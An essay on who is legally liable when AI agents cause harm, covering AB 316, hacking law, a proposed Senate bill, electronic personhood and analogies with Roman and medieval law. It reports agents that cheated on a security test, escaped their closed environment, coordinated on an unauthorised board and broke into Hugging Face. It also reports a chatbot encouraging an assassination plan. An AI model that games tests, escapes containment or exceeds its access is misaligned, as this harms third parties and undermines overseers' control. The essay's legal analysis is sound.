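California has banned this excuse more generally. Under AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, a person or company sued over an AI system they developed, modified or used may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

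AB 316's ban matters because, under an old rule in negligence law, a careless person may not be liable for harm that someone else freely chose to cause. For example, a builder who carelessly leaves a ladder against a house may not have to pay for what a burglar steals by climbing it. Without the ban, a developer could try to avoid liability by arguing that its AI system, like the burglar, made its own choice.

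But the law creates no new liability, and defendants keep their other defences. The developer of the pharmacy agent that misread 2.5 milligrams as 25 could not argue that the agent acted on its own. It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the error, or that the pharmacist who failed to check the box was partly at fault. A victim who sues for negligence may therefore lose for much the same reason that Matthias gave, as long as the developer bases its defence on foreseeability and not on the agent's autonomy.

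Schneier wants the law to treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. If a company would be liable for a human writer's mistakes, he argues, letting it off because it used AI would reward it for replacing the writer. This works well for chatbots and search summaries, but employers are not liable for everything their employees do. If a delivery driver burgles a house on his lunch break, his employer usually owes the householder nothing. A company could similarly claim that its AI agents had stopped doing their job, and might be tempted to do so in a case like the July break-in at Hugging Face. AB 316 leaves less room for that argument because it applies regardless of how independently the software behaved.

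### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July 2026, and five days later OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own. According to the law firm DWT, the evaluators at METR found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them carried out the attack.

The agents were trying to cheat on a security test, and no human had told them to attack Hugging Face. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, notes that the law would be clear if a person had carried out the attack. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission, so a prosecutor would have to find someone with that intention.

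A prosecutor cannot charge the agents, because criminal law does not treat software as something that can commit a crime. OpenAI's staff meant the agents to take a test in a closed environment, and nothing made public suggests that any of them intended a break-in. The company is a legal person and can commit crimes, but American courts convict companies by attributing to them what their employees did and intended at work, so if no employee intended a break-in, a court has no such intent to attribute to OpenAI.

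Parts of the statute cover people who damage a computer recklessly or even by accident, but only if they accessed it intentionally. Victims can also sue under the statute, but they must show that someone violated it, so they face the same obstacle. Hugging Face could still sue under ordinary negligence law. Roll Call reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing in September that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, could limit hacking laws. He recommended state injury law and the federal ban on unfair trade practices as alternatives.

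Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow in 2021, intending to kill the Queen. When he told a chatbot that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed, and it later encouraged his plan. Krook thinks a human who had written those messages would probably have been guilty as an accessory. The chatbot could not be guilty, because it has no guilty mind in law. Krook also imagines an AI agent that commits a crime by hiring several people online, each of whom does one innocent-looking errand without knowing the plan.

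The gap in the law appears when no one involved expected what the agent did. But a person who orders an agent to break into a company is as guilty as one who uses any other tool to do it, and a manager who watched a break-in happen and deliberately let it continue might be guilty too.

### What the Hawley–Murphy bill would change

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act about ten weeks after OpenAI's admission. According to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, the bill would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. Hawley said it would hold developers responsible for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. The bill would also clarify that the criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and to anyone who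 deploys an agent to commit a crime.

In criminal law, being reckless usually means knowing about a serious and unjustified risk and taking it anyway. A court would therefore ask whether anyone at OpenAI knew that the agents might get out and went ahead regardless, rather than whether anyone wanted the break-in. The two employees who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring would become important witnesses. OpenAI would point to whatever it had done to isolate the test.

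OpenAI was both developer and operator in July, but the developer and the operator are often different companies. Suppose a shop gives an AI agent the passwords to all its accounts, turns off the developer's safeguards and tells it to find out what a competitor charges. If the agent breaks into the competitor's computers, the shop may have been reckless even if the developer was not.

| Rule | What someone must prove | Would it cover the July break-in? |
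|---|---|---|
| Present federal hacking law | A person intended the unauthorised access | Probably not |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Reckless design or reckless deployment | Only if OpenAI knew of a serious risk and took it anyway |
| Negligence | Carelessness that caused a foreseeable kind of harm | Yes, if a careful company would have contained the agents better |
| Strict liability | The agents caused the harm | Yes |

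Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. Krook goes further and proposes strict liability offences for developers whose systems cause public harm. For crimes, Hawley and Murphy's recklessness standard seems better because it avoids convicting people who did nothing wrong, which was Duff's objection to strict criminal liability. The objection is weaker when only a company is on trial, since nobody goes to prison. But Hugging Face did not agree to take part in OpenAI's test, and it seems wrong to make it prove recklessness, or even carelessness, to get its costs back.

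DWT reports that the similarly named AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced on the day of OpenAI's admission, would give consumers the right to use AI agents on large online platforms. It does not settle who bears the loss when an agent goes beyond its instructions.

### Electronic persons

If intent and control are hard to find in a human being, one response is to make the machine itself liable for the damage. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several ways of handling harm by robots. One was to give the most sophisticated autonomous robots, in the long run, the status of "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause. In the same resolution, Parliament said that responsibility must, at least for now, lie with a human and not a robot.

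In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law, ethics and other fields published an open letter against giving robots legal personhood. They argued that no existing model of legal personhood suits a robot. If its status resembled a human being's, it would acquire rights, such as rights to dignity and pay. If its status resembled a company's, people would have to represent and direct it. They also thought the European Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, partly because of science fiction.

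The last criticism is much less convincing after what 1,200 agents did in July. The argument about human rights was never strong, because the law can grant some rights and withhold others. A company, for example, can own a house but cannot marry. The letter's best point is its comparison with companies. When a court fines a company, its employees or shareholders lose something, so they have a reason to change what it does. An AI agent could probably read a summons and pay the fine, but it is doubtful that losing the money would matter to it.

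The Commission never proposed a legal status for electronic persons. In October 2020 the Parliament reversed its earlier position and wrote that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience.

### Companies, rivers and slaves

Legal personhood is different from moral personhood, which belongs to beings that can be responsible for what they do or that others can wrong. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, with two guardians to speak for it, but nobody concluded that the river had become morally responsible for floods. Roman law, by contrast, treated slaves as property even though they were human beings with consciences. So a parliament's decision to grant or refuse an AI system legal personhood would not show whether the system was a moral agent.

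Roman law also offers a model for deciding who pays and how much. A master could let a slave run a business with a fund called a *peculium*. If the business failed to pay a supplier, the supplier could sue the master, but usually only for the value of the fund plus anything the master had gained. A master who had ordered the deal himself owed the full amount. Ugo Pagallo, a legal philosopher, has suggested a similar arrangement for robots, in which an owner would set aside a sum for each machine and people who dealt with it would know how much they could recover.

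The slave did not have to be a legal person for this arrangement to work, because the master was the defendant. The arrangement does not transfer well to accidents, however. A supplier can ask how large the fund is before delivering any wine, but Hugging Face could not ask before the agents arrived. Under a separate Roman rule for theft and damage by a slave, the master either paid the victim or handed the slave over. A developer who handed over a copy of an AI model would lose very little.

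### Would personhood protect the companies?

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued in 2017 that companies would use electronic persons to avoid liability. That would depend on whether everyone else remained liable alongside the electronic person.

Suppose a developer registers an agent as a legal person and gives it a fund of €100,000, and the agent then does €2 million of damage. If only the agent is liable, the victim recovers 5% of the loss and the developer keeps whatever the agent has earned for it. The developer would also have too little reason to prevent the accident, like the developer with only $50 million in assets. If the developer remains fully liable as well, the agent's fund does no harm and might pay the victim sooner. But compulsory insurance would do that too, without creating a new kind of legal person.

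Legal personhood for AI either protects the company or adds very little. The criticism that it protects companies was fair for the 2017 resolution, which also suggested limiting the liability of manufacturers and owners who paid into a compensation fund. Developers can already limit what they owe by using a subsidiary with few assets, but that is no reason to give them another way.

Legal personhood for AI would probably not help victims when nobody can find the owner, as with the OpenClaw agent that attacked a software maintainer, because an untraceable owner is unlikely to have paid into a fund to compensate them. A government could require every agent to have such a fund before it can trade, but whoever registered the fund would have to give a name, and the victim could then sue that person directly.

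Some American states have ruled out AI personhood in advance, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would do the same and also prevent AI systems from marrying or owning property. Idaho's law also denies personhood to animals and "environmental elements", which apparently include rivers. These bans stop a company from setting up its software as a separate defendant, but they do not establish who should pay instead. AB 316 is more useful to a victim, because companies can blame an autonomous machine without calling it a person. If AI systems turned out to have interests that deserved legal protection, a legislature could repeal its ban.

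### Dogs, foxes and wolves

*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) reports that Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, want to sort AI systems the way medieval English law sorted animals, by how dangerous they are and whether someone can be held to account for them. The researchers thereby avoid the question of what an AI system is.

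| | Someone can be held to account | Nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| **Lower risk** | Ordinary dog: a city's advice chatbot | Fox: an open model that thousands of developers have copied and altered |
| **Higher risk** | Dangerous dog: a system that helps decide which emergency patients to treat first | Wolf: a network of agents that earns money and creates more agents |

Responsibility for AI can be compared to responsibility for animals. The owner of an ordinary dog corrects its mistakes and compensates anyone it harms. Dangerous dogs also need closer regulation. People mostly tolerate foxes, but in the equivalent case for AI, someone who released a malicious model, or was extremely careless, could still be liable. Medieval authorities had wolves killed.

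The scheme has a clear advantage over electronic personhood. Weinstock and colleagues treat the missing owner as part of the danger, whereas a legislature that makes an ownerless machine a legal person accepts that no human will answer for it. Some medieval courts in continental Europe put animals on trial. In 1386 a court at Falaise in Normandy had a sow hanged for killing a child, but the punishment gave the sow's owner no particular reason to pen animals more securely.

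The systems are harder to sort than the table makes it seem. The researchers' example of an ordinary dog is MyCity, a chatbot that New York City launched to advise businesses. It told them that they could take a share of workers' tips and dismiss employees who reported sexual harassment. If an employer followed that advice, a woman could lose her job for reporting harassment, and she would not consider the risk low. The same open model can also be a fox when it suggests code and a wolf when someone connects it to a bank account and leaves it running.

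Farrar presents the Hugging Face break-in as one version of the wolf scenario. But OpenAI identified the agents as its own within days, so they were more like dangerous dogs that had got out. If escaping turned a dog into a wolf, an owner could shed responsibility by losing control of it. English judges took the opposite view in *May v Burdett* (1846). They held that a man who kept a monkey he knew to be dangerous had to pay a woman it had bitten, although she had not shown that he was careless with it. The keeper's knowledge mattered in that case, and after July 2026 developers of such agents cannot easily say they did not know the agents might escape.

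Governments may be unable to eliminate AI agents that have no owner, as medieval kings tried to do with wolves. Edward I ordered the extermination of wolves in several English counties in 1281, but they probably survived in the country for another two centuries. Destroying every copy of a model that thousands of people had downloaded would be even harder. A government would be more likely to succeed if it required banks and hosting companies to refuse any agent without a registered owner.
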